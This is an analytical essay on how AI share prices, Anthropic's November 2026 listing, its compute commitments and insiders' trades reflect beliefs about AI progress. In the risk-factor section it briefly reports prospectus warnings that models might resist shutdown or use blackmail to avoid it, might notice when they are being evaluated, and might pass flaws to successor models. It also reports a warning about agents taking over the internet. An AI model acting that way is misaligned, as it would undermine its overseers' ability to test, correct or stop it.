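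Other large financial firms were optimistic too. Morgan Stanley said the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Mint. Investment banks earn fees when companies issue shares and bonds, so their optimism warrants some caution. The research firm Capital Economics was more pessimistic. In September it expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,250 by the end of the year and then fall by more than 20% by the end of 2027 as an AI bubble burst, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

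### Whether prices can fall because insiders are right

AI shares fell in the same month that METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and Lifland brought his forecast forward by three years. Investors may have disbelieved the insiders, or some may have believed them and sold because very powerful AI could bring regulation, pauses and public opposition.

The earlier example of a $1.4 trillion company, worth $5 trillion if AI advances fast and $0.5 trillion if it does not, shows how this could work. Suppose new evidence doubles investors' estimate of the chance of fast progress from 20% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the company's value rises to $2.3 trillion. But suppose investors also come to think that fast progress would bring restrictions with a probability of 70%, and that the company would be worth only $1 trillion under them. Its value becomes

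0.4 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = $1.18 trillion.

The value falls by 16% even though investors have become twice as confident in fast progress. In this example, the better news about AI lowers the price whenever the chance of restrictions is above about 56%.

The table lists the main trading days and the AI news that market reports linked to each. Other news, especially about oil and interest rates, also affected prices on most of these days.

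| Date | AI news | Kind of news | Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Laboratory heads ask for a slowdown | Safety and policy | −0.8% |
| 28 September | OpenAI pauses training | Safety | −1.1% |
| 8 October | OpenAI's run rate is lower than signalled | Revenue | −1.4% |
| 5 November | Democrats' victory threatens data-centre building | Politics and debt | −6.4% |
| 3 December | US agency warns that AI threatens encryption | Capability | +0.9% |

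The September sell-off fits the argument best. Amodei asked for a slowdown because he thought AI was becoming dangerously capable, and investors sold the companies that a slowdown would hurt most. But the fall was small, and the rise in software shares suggests that investors were reacting more to the proposed slowdown than to the claim about AI's capabilities.

The November fall fits less well, because it followed opposition to data centres rather than fear of the models inside them. There is still an indirect connection, since companies build so many data centres because they expect AI to become very useful, and the building provokes opposition. But people would oppose the building even if those expectations were wrong, so we cannot infer from the fall whether the insiders were right.

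The argument is therefore plausible, and it identifies a real weakness in using AI share prices to forecast AI progress. But there is little evidence that it explains much of the autumn's losses. Debt, politics and doubts about revenue can account for most of them, even if investors' beliefs about AI capability did not change.

### Early December

AI shares began to recover at the end of November. On 1 December the semiconductor index rose 4.7%. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), thought sellers were losing their ability to push prices down, because bad headlines no longer produced new lows. After the decline, BlackRock's research institute recommended buying more American shares.

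Shares had only partly recovered by 3 December, when the Nasdaq Composite was about 10% below its level of 7 October. The S&P 500 traded at about 17 times its expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023. Traders thought the Federal Reserve was almost certain to raise its rate again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

The clearest capability news of the period came the same week. Anthropic disclosed that an internal version of Claude could solve mathematical problems considered important to cryptography, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*. On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said AI companies had told it about recent discoveries. These discoveries, combined with advances in quantum computing, could be "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, PBS News' *Bitcoin falls sharply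 while U.S. stocks swing* (2026) reports.

Investors reacted strongly the next day, perhaps because a warning from a government agency was more credible than a claim from a company that had just sold shares to the public. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler rose by about 14%. Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell to about $52,000, its lowest price in two years, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*. The main share indices opened lower but recovered, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 0.06%. Investors evidently took the new capability seriously, but they responded by moving money between assets rather than revaluing the whole market.

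## Anthropic's stock-market listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Until then, stock-market investors could bet on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only through companies with other large businesses. For example, SpaceX, which listed in June, owns the AI laboratory xAI but also launches rockets. Anthropic earns its money mainly from its Claude models, so its share price is tied unusually closely to the profits from frontier AI.

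### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimate to $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. After AI shares fell on 5 November, they were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

The first and larger cut followed news about the business rather than the fall in the market. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because OpenAI gained customers, computing power was short and some companies switched to cheaper open models. Investors were therefore marking the company down while, as METR later reported, its models were improving faster than before.

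Demand for the shares was still strong. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83. Brad Gerstner, an early investor in the company, said his firm had asked for $5 billion of shares while reducing its holdings in chip and data-centre companies. The shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17.

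News reports disagree about the company's value at these prices because they count different shares. Some count only outstanding shares, which Anthropic has already issued, while others use a fully diluted count, which adds employee options and other shares not yet issued. For the first close, FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gives $1.28 trillion, which is consistent with outstanding shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives about $1.75 trillion, which is consistent with the fully diluted count. The table applies both counts to each price.

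| Date | Share price | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

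For unpublished values, the table uses the share counts implied by the published ones, roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding and 18.1 billion fully diluted. A News gives a third figure of $1.4 trillion at the offer price, which is close to the fully diluted value before adding the $107 billion that Anthropic raised from the listing and a private share sale.

The Paypers does not specify which share count investors used for their October and November estimates. They probably used the fully diluted count, since the planned price of $70 to $78 a share values the company at $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion on that count and only about $1 trillion on the other. If so, the offer price was above what most buyers had been discussing two weeks earlier, and the first trade returned the company's value to the $2 trillion estimated in early October.

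The price then swung widely. The shares closed below $83 on 24 November, their fourth day of trading (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They fell to a low of just under $74 the next day, then rose more than 60% from that low by 3 December. The swings may be partly explained by the size of the listing, in which Anthropic sold only about 5% of its fully diluted shares. When few shares are available, a small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the price, and sceptics have trouble borrowing shares to sell short.

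### A $104 billion loss that cost little cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, and about $17 billion of that came in the third quarter. For the same nine months, the company reported a net loss of $104 billion, more than three times its revenue.

Most of this loss, $94.3 billion, came from a change in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for a note that it can exchange for 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. The company must then record that it owes $2 billion more, which counts as a loss even though it has paid nobody. The debt is removed from the company's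 accounts when the lender exchanges the note for shares.

The loss therefore came largely from investors valuing Anthropic more highly. The other shareholders do bear a cost, because in the example they gave up $3 billion of shares for $1 billion of cash. But that cost is their smaller stake in the company, which a share count that includes the lender's shares already reflects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the notes effectively converted already and points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

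The operating result gives a better picture of the business because it leaves out financing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, covers the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion from the prospectus. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion* puts the loss at more than $8 billion, but that figure appears to be the net loss minus the charge for the notes, so it still includes other non-operating costs.

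Ali's *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company was close to breaking even while growing very fast, but it had not yet shown that it could earn large profits.

### Working backwards from the price

A share price can be turned into a rough forecast of revenue. Suppose investors want their money to grow by 10% a year for ten years, and the company pays no dividends in that time. The fully diluted value of $1.8 trillion at the first close must then reach 1.8 × 1.1¹⁰ = $4.7 trillion. If shares in a mature Anthropic sell for 25 times yearly profit, it must earn $187 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, it needs about $620 billion of revenue. In symbols,

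revenue needed = value today × (1 + yearly return)¹⁰ / (price-to-profit multiple × profit margin).

Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, so it must grow about ninefold, or by 25% a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2036 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $620 billion | 25% |
| Value of $1.3 trillion (outstanding shares only) | $450 billion | 21% |
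| Value of $2.2 trillion (3 December) | $760 billion | 27% |
| 40 times profit | $390 billion | 19% |
| 15 times profit | $1,040 billion | 31% |
| 20% profit margin | $930 billion | 30% |
| 10% profit margin | $1,870 billion | 39% |
| 15% yearly return | $970 billion | 30% |

An investor who uses the row for outstanding shares will underestimate the revenue needed by more than a quarter, because employees with options will eventually claim part of the profit.

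The revenue Anthropic would need to justify its first closing price depends most on its profit margin. In the first half of 2026, that margin was 10%, even on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. If competition kept it there, the company would need nearly $1.9 trillion of revenue.

The required growth rate depends much less on which day's price one uses. It was about 21% a year at the low of 25 November and 27% at the close on 3 December. Compounded over ten years, that small difference is enough to explain a gain of more than 60% in the share price, so investors need not have changed their minds much about AI that week.

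Growth of 25% a year would be a steep slowdown for a company whose revenue had just multiplied by 13. If revenue doubled in each of the next three years, it would reach $544 billion in 2029. On the same assumptions about profit, Anthropic would then be worth $4.1 trillion, or $3.1 trillion in today's money. Investors confident of three more doublings should have been willing to pay about 70% more than the first closing price.

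The early years matter most in this calculation. Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* reported in August that the valuation depended on this forecast. If revenue reaches $190-200 billion in 2028, it needs to grow by only about 16% a year afterwards to reach $620 billion in 2036.

The price is therefore justified only if Anthropic becomes one of the world's most profitable companies, which does not require AI to match people at most work, let alone economic growth to take off. Someone who expected AI to be only extremely useful office software, sold at high margins by a few companies, could reasonably have bought the shares at $97.

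### Damodaran's valuation and the bear case

Aswath Damodaran, the valuation professor who had warned about Nvidia's price after the DeepSeek sell-off, published a $1.475 trillion valuation of Anthropic's equity two days after the company filed its prospectus. He later cut this to about $1.35 trillion to allow for higher computing costs and more regulation. He divided it by a share count that included options to get $77 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. His figures are therefore comparable with the fully diluted values.

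Damodaran expects the market for AI products to reach at least $5 trillion a year, and Anthropic's revenue to approach $1 trillion by 2036. He assumes that three-quarters of its revenue will come from premium models with a 40% operating margin and the rest from cheap ones with a 10% margin. This gives an overall margin of 32.5%, which he lowers to 27.5% to account for the cost of regulation.

He assumes more revenue than the simple calculation did but arrives at a lower value, for two main reasons. First, his margin is before tax. If tax takes a quarter of the profit, revenue of $1 trillion leaves about $206 billion in after-tax profit. Valued at 25 times profit and discounted at his rate of 9.74%, that is worth about $2 trillion today. Second, he treats Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power as a debt of nearly $500 billion. Subtracting that debt leaves about $1.5 trillion, before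 adding the company's cash and subtracting the further investment it will need.

He also published a best and a worst case, which Mint describes:

| | Best case | Base case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 27.5% | Close to that of cheap models |
| Discount rate | 7.79% | 9.74% | – |
| Value of equity | $4.04 trillion | $1.475 trillion | −$373 billion |

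In the worst case, Anthropic's revenue almost triples from its third-quarter rate, but the company fails because it cannot pay for the computing power it has ordered. Shareholders would then lose everything, even if AI kept improving and spreading.

As in the earlier example of a $1.4 trillion company, the same price can reflect several different beliefs. At a fully diluted value of $1.8 trillion, investors could be nearly certain of an outcome slightly better than Damodaran's base case, or they could see a 45% chance of his best case and a 55% chance that the shares become worthless.

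Damodaran was uneasy that his $77 was so close to the $83 the banks had set, and said he would rather buy at a discount. He also called the share structure, which leaves the founders with 50.1% of the votes, "one designed in hell for shareholders". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh other aims against profit. Outside shareholders might reasonably pay less for a company they cannot control, whatever they believe about its technology.

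Other critics thought the price far too high. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, notes that the research firm New Constructs had valued the company at as little as $144 billion in October. That figure is very pessimistic, because accepting it means expecting revenue to shrink or good profits never to arrive. With a 10% return and a multiple of 25, $144 billion would be a fair price even if revenue never grew again, as long as Anthropic earned a 22% margin on its current sales.

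ION Analytics' *Anthropic's record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) had explained in September how that could happen. Finance chiefs might decide that AI does not earn back its cost, free open models might take customers, and the large AI companies might start a price war. The slower third quarter gave some support to the worry about open models. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, raised a milder doubt about how fast businesses would adopt AI. He told NPR, whose report WGCU carried, that radios spread from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade but washing machines took several decades, and that it was unclear which of them business AI would resemble.

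The bear case was strongest on margins. Anthropic had shown it could find customers, and it needed less growth than it had recently achieved. But no frontier laboratory had yet shown that it could keep 30% of its revenue as profit while paying for the next model and competing with cheaper ones.

### What Anthropic says about powerful AI

Amodei expects far more from AI than is needed to justify Anthropic's share price. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. On the day of the listing, he wrote that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. In the prospectus, Anthropic predicts that AI will change every sector of the economy in ways "greater than the impact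 of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet".

Even Damodaran's best case, revenue of $1.5 trillion, is only a little over 1% of what the world economy produces today. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, so the wider economic effect could be several times larger, but it would still fall well short of what Amodei describes.

His timeline is also much shorter than the ten years in the calculation. In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure that each system is safe before releasing it. An investor who believed both statements might still not have paid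 more for the shares, because they would expect very capable models but also expect Anthropic to hold some of them back.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would slow down much on its own. He reads the prospectus as committing the company to give outside evaluators access, but as making any real slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The plan is better evidence of the company's beliefs than its general praise of AI, because the plan is specific and investors will be able to check whether it works.

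### Why a stated risk is weak evidence of belief

Anthropic devotes 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, the section on what could hurt shareholders. It states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to detect. New models could also arrive faster than the company can test them.

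In a September draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may notice when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*).

These are startling warnings to give prospective shareholders, but US law requires companies to disclose their main risks before they list. Shareholders can sue if a company hid a risk that later harms them, so including a warning is much less risky than leaving it out. Anthropic's leaders had also talked about catastrophe for years, so omitting it would have been hard to explain to a court.

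Suppose an outsider thinks Anthropic's directors are equally likely to take catastrophe seriously or to privately consider it remote. Directors who take it seriously would include the warning, say, 99% of the time. The others might include it 90% of the time on legal advice. Reading the warning should then raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the directors take catastrophe seriously from 50% to only 52%.

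The length of the risk-factors section proves little either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, although few people expect quantum computers to threaten humanity's survival. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

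Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus, if anything, understates what Anthropic believes. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. His view is plausible, since the company wanted to satisfy its lawyers without frightening investors.

Shareholders also have little reason to price in extinction, since no other investment would protect them from it. They have more reason to price in a smaller disaster. Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident at any AI laboratory could bring public anger and sweeping regulation, which would hurt Anthropic's shares much more than a supermarket's.

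Actions that cost money are better evidence of belief. According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026), news emerged at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The cost was modest. At a 10% discount rate, delaying every future profit by six weeks lowers a company's value by about 1%.

### The rally of early December

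News of the delay came out on Monday 30 November, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports. From the close on 27 November to the close on 3 December, they gained 31.7%, while the Nasdaq 100 gained 3.3%. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026) attributes the rise to the company's research on encryption and favourable reports from Wall Street analysts. The investment bank Baird set a target of $125 a share in one of these reports.

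If the encryption research was the main cause, this is one of the few cases where news of a new AI capability clearly raised the price of its developer. Breaking encryption brings in little revenue directly, so investors would have had to treat the research as a sign of what Claude could do at other tasks.

But traders could also have bought early because they expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100, when funds that track the index must buy the shares whatever their managers think of AI. Analysts had predicted in November that Anthropic would soon join, and news that it would do so on 21 December came after trading closed on 3 December. JPMorgan expects the funds to need more than $12 billion worth of shares, roughly 9% of those sold in the listing.

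The shares slipped again that night, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its own target for the quarter. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports Anthropic at $117.12 in overnight trading, down 3.2%, while Nvidia lost nearly 5%. A rival's weak sales could mean that Anthropic is winning customers or that businesses want less AI than investors had hoped. The fall suggests that investors gave more weight to the second possibility, although some may only have been taking profits after a rise of almost a third in a week.

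## What insiders do with their own money

Insiders' financial decisions might reveal more about their beliefs than their speeches do. Making a forecast costs them little, but if it is wrong, they can lose a lot of money on a contract for computing power or on shares they refused to sell.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $447.5 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within a year. That $69.8 billion is about equal to a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

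The total is large, but some of Amodei's forecasts seem to warrant more. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said he had a hunch that AI resembling a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that he could be off by a year or two. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of computing power to run such a country.

Amodei answered that it would be fatal for revenue to arrive even slightly later than planned. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But a laboratory must reserve data centres a year or two ahead and pay for them whether or not the customers come. If revenue grows by a factor g each year but arrives d years late, it is only g^(−d) times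 the planned amount, while the bills stay the same.

| Expected yearly growth | Revenue if six months late | Revenue if one year late |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 58% of plan | 33% of plan |
| Fivefold | 45% of plan | 20% of plan |
| Tenfold | 32% of plan | 10% of plan |

A delay hurts a laboratory more when it expects faster growth. In another of Amodei's illustrations, a laboratory spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of that computing to train new models and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half. At that ratio of revenue to computing, a laboratory expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of computing. The table compares this with an order of $200 billion, ignoring all other costs.

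| | Order of $667 billion | Order of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue arrives on time | $333 billion profit | $100 billion profit |
| Revenue arrives a year late | $567 billion loss | $100 billion loss |

If the laboratory is 80% sure that revenue will arrive on time, the large order earns $153 billion on average, against $60 billion for the smaller one, but it also carries a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines in September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. That would cover the smaller loss but only about a quarter of the larger one.

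A cautious laboratory therefore decides how much to order mainly by the worst outcome it wants to survive. Two such laboratories with equal reserves might order similar amounts even if one is 60% sure of fast growth and the other is 90% sure.

Patel objected that Anthropic's purchases would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei said this was not his view, and that he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. He pointed out that the industry was roughly tripling its computing power each year, which would bring its yearly spending into the trillions by 2028 or 2029. Patel's objection still holds for Anthropic alone, because its purchases are consistent with either timeline.

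The contracts Anthropic has signed are a much smaller bet than one on tenfold growth would be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. At Amodei's illustrative ratio, that much spending on computing corresponds to about $155 billion of annual revenue, a little over twice the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, since it usually books capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead.

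Anthropic also cannot easily withdraw from its commitments. An earlier draft of its prospectus put them at $518 billion in total, about 80% of which it either could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of how much it used. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that the company must pay Google the difference if it spends less there than it promised. The main exception was its deals with xAI, most of which it could cancel with 90 days' notice.

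Suppliers and lenders bear part of the risk of Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it, including about $35 billion for Google-designed chips, much of which Broadcom has agreed to support if Anthropic stops paying. In a later deal worth $63 billion, Broadcom could have to cover up to about $43 billion. Anthropic may also pay some of its lease bills by issuing notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Because others would share the losses, the contracts are weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But the terms show that Broadcom, which knows the business well, was willing to take a financial risk on Anthropic's growth.

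Caution was also expensive. In the third quarter, customers wanted more computing capacity than Anthropic had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that this costs significantly more than capacity under long-term contracts.

### Employees who sold early

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold billions of dollars of shares. Before a company lists, employees usually sell through a tender offer, in which outside investors or the company buy shares at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* and The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* describe Anthropic's offers, and *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) covers OpenAI's.

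| Date | Company | Size | Company valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $6 billion | $350 billion | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, for an average of about $11 million each. According to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*, about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million, and some of them might have sold more if they could. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

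Any of these sellers who acted on private doubts gave up large gains. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that an Anthropic share, adjusted for a later split, cost $5.61 in early 2025, $25.91 in early 2026 and $83 at the listing. Someone who sold the permitted maximum of $2 million in 2025 gave up shares that would have been worth about $30 million at the listing price.

### Good reasons to sell a promising share

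Employees may be sensible to sell shares they expect to rise, because most of their wealth may depend on one company. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and nothing else. She thinks they have an 80% chance of tripling and a 20% chance of becoming worthless, so their expected value is $24 million. If her attitude to risk matches γ = 1 in the interest-rate calculations, she does best to sell 30% and hold the proceeds in a safe asset. If it matches γ = 2, she does best to sell 62%. Her job depends on the same company, which is a reason to sell even more.

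Tax is another reason. American employees often owe income tax when they receive shares outright, and may have to sell some to pay it.

Others want to give money away. Some OpenAI employees moved shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give an immediate tax deduction. Anthropic matches its employees' donations, which contributed a $2 billion charge to its third-quarter results. A sale can also reflect a belief in fast progress. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may be especially eager to sell, because money for safety research would be most useful before then.

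Research on ordinary companies also suggests that insiders' sales reveal little. The economists Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee studied trades by insiders at American companies between 1975 and 1995. Shares that insiders bought tended to do well afterwards, particularly at small companies, but insiders' sales did not predict poor returns. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski later separated insiders who traded in the same month year after year from those who traded irregularly. Only the irregular trades predicted future returns.

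Tender offers resemble the regular kind of trade because the company chooses the date. Most later sales by Anthropic's staff will resemble it too. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before the sale.

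### Insider shares in the listing

Anthropic's seven founders sold about 23.65 million shares in the listing for nearly $2 billion. Amodei sold 3.4 million of them for about $280 million. A founder who owned 1% of the company would have sold only about 2.6% of that stake by selling the same number of shares. The founders must keep most of their remaining shares for up to a year, so they still have a large financial stake in how the company performs.

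Other insiders could sell much more. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 316 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price, were free to trade from the first day, about a third as many as were sold in the listing. Anthropic's shares fell as much as 10% in premarket trading the next morning. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* links the fall to fear of insider selling.

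The 316 million is a maximum, since nobody had to sell. AI shares in Asia and the United States were also falling at the same time. Investors could also have feared these sales because so few Anthropic shares were available to trade, without thinking that insiders knew something bad.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former insider, made a much bolder bet. He worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That year he published "Situational Awareness", an essay predicting rapid AI progress, and started a hedge fund with the same name. (A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices.)

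Aschenbrenner's thesis was that increasingly powerful AI would require an enormous build-out of chips, memory, data centres and power supplies, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. His fund invested in suppliers of these and shorted software companies such as Adobe. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'* reports that CNBC put the fund's peak assets at $45 billion, while the New York Times put them at about $30 billion.

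Aschenbrenner's fund lost money on both its holdings and its short positions in July. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* describes a November investor letter in which he disclosed that the fund had begun July with $1.60 of holdings and $1 of short positions for each dollar of its investors' money. Its shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, while shares in some of the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%.

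The fund lost 67% from its June high. If its holdings had fallen by an average of 30% and the shares it had sold short had risen by 19%, it would have lost 1.6 × 30% + 19% = 67%. An investor with the same holdings, but no borrowing or short positions, would have lost 30%.

The fund's lenders demanded their money, and it sold about $16 billion of listed shares in a single trade, reportedly to the rival hedge fund Citadel. Some of the shares soon recovered. This was the danger described earlier, that a borrower may have to sell before the forecast can come true.

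In early September, Aschenbrenner bought into many of the same companies again, this time largely through call options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the owner can lose no more than the option cost. Within days Amodei, a current insider, published his essay asking for a slowdown. Aschenbrenner, a former insider who had bet on fast progress, was losing money as a result. Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* reports that the shares and funds tied to his purchases opened between 5% and 8% lower the following Monday.

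The fund's next regulatory filing listed more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, as well as smaller stakes in data-centre companies and options on Nebius and the memory-chip maker Sandisk. All of these holdings fell in the autumn, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*. SharonAI lost 58% in October and another 11% by mid-November, which would have cut a $440 million stake to about $165 million if the fund kept all its shares.

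### What filings and returns leave out

The filing doesn't show whether it did. Large American investment managers must list their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. SharonAI's share price had already more than halved when the public learned that the fund had owned shares at the end of September.

These filings mainly cover US-listed shares and options on them. They leave out short positions, borrowing and stakes in private companies. The fund's filings would not have shown how much it had borrowed, or its stake in Anthropic, which was private until November and which the fund kept through the July sale. They would probably also have left out SK Hynix and Kioxia, which trade mainly in Seoul and Tokyo. Option positions can look much larger than they are, because managers report the value of the underlying shares instead of the price they paid for the options.

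Reported returns are also hard to interpret because they depend on the period measured. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to September. The two figures are consistent, since a 439% gain in the first half turns $100 into $539, and a 65% loss then leaves about $189. But someone who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 left at the end of September.

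Even the 88.5% is weak evidence of foresight. Chip shares as a group had gained more than 80% by early October, so someone who bought a fund of them in January would have done almost as well without borrowing.

The large gain in the first half does not prove foresight. Suppose one in ten managers who borrow heavily to bet on AI understands where it is going, and that such a manager has a 30% chance of a gain like this in a good half-year, compared with 10% for the others. After seeing the gain, an observer should put the chance that this manager has insight at only 25%. The July loss does not refute his forecasts of AI progress either, because borrowing would have made a large loss likely in any sharp fall. The fund's many positions depended on much the same theme, so they amount to little more than one bet.

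Aschenbrenner still believes in that theme. In the November letter he accepted responsibility for the losses and wrote that the fund "should never have been at risk". He also predicted that Claude would automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027. His fund calculated that Anthropic's run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of that year, or $420 billion under tighter constraints, and he called the shares "shockingly cheap".

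### Whether insiders exaggerate

He stood to gain from that optimism. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* reports that the fund owned part of Anthropic and that he was discussing a relaunch with banks and possible investors. People who still work at laboratories have even larger stakes in what investors believe. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that he held about $30 billion of its equity, so a forecast that raised the company's value by 1% would make him about $300 million richer on paper.

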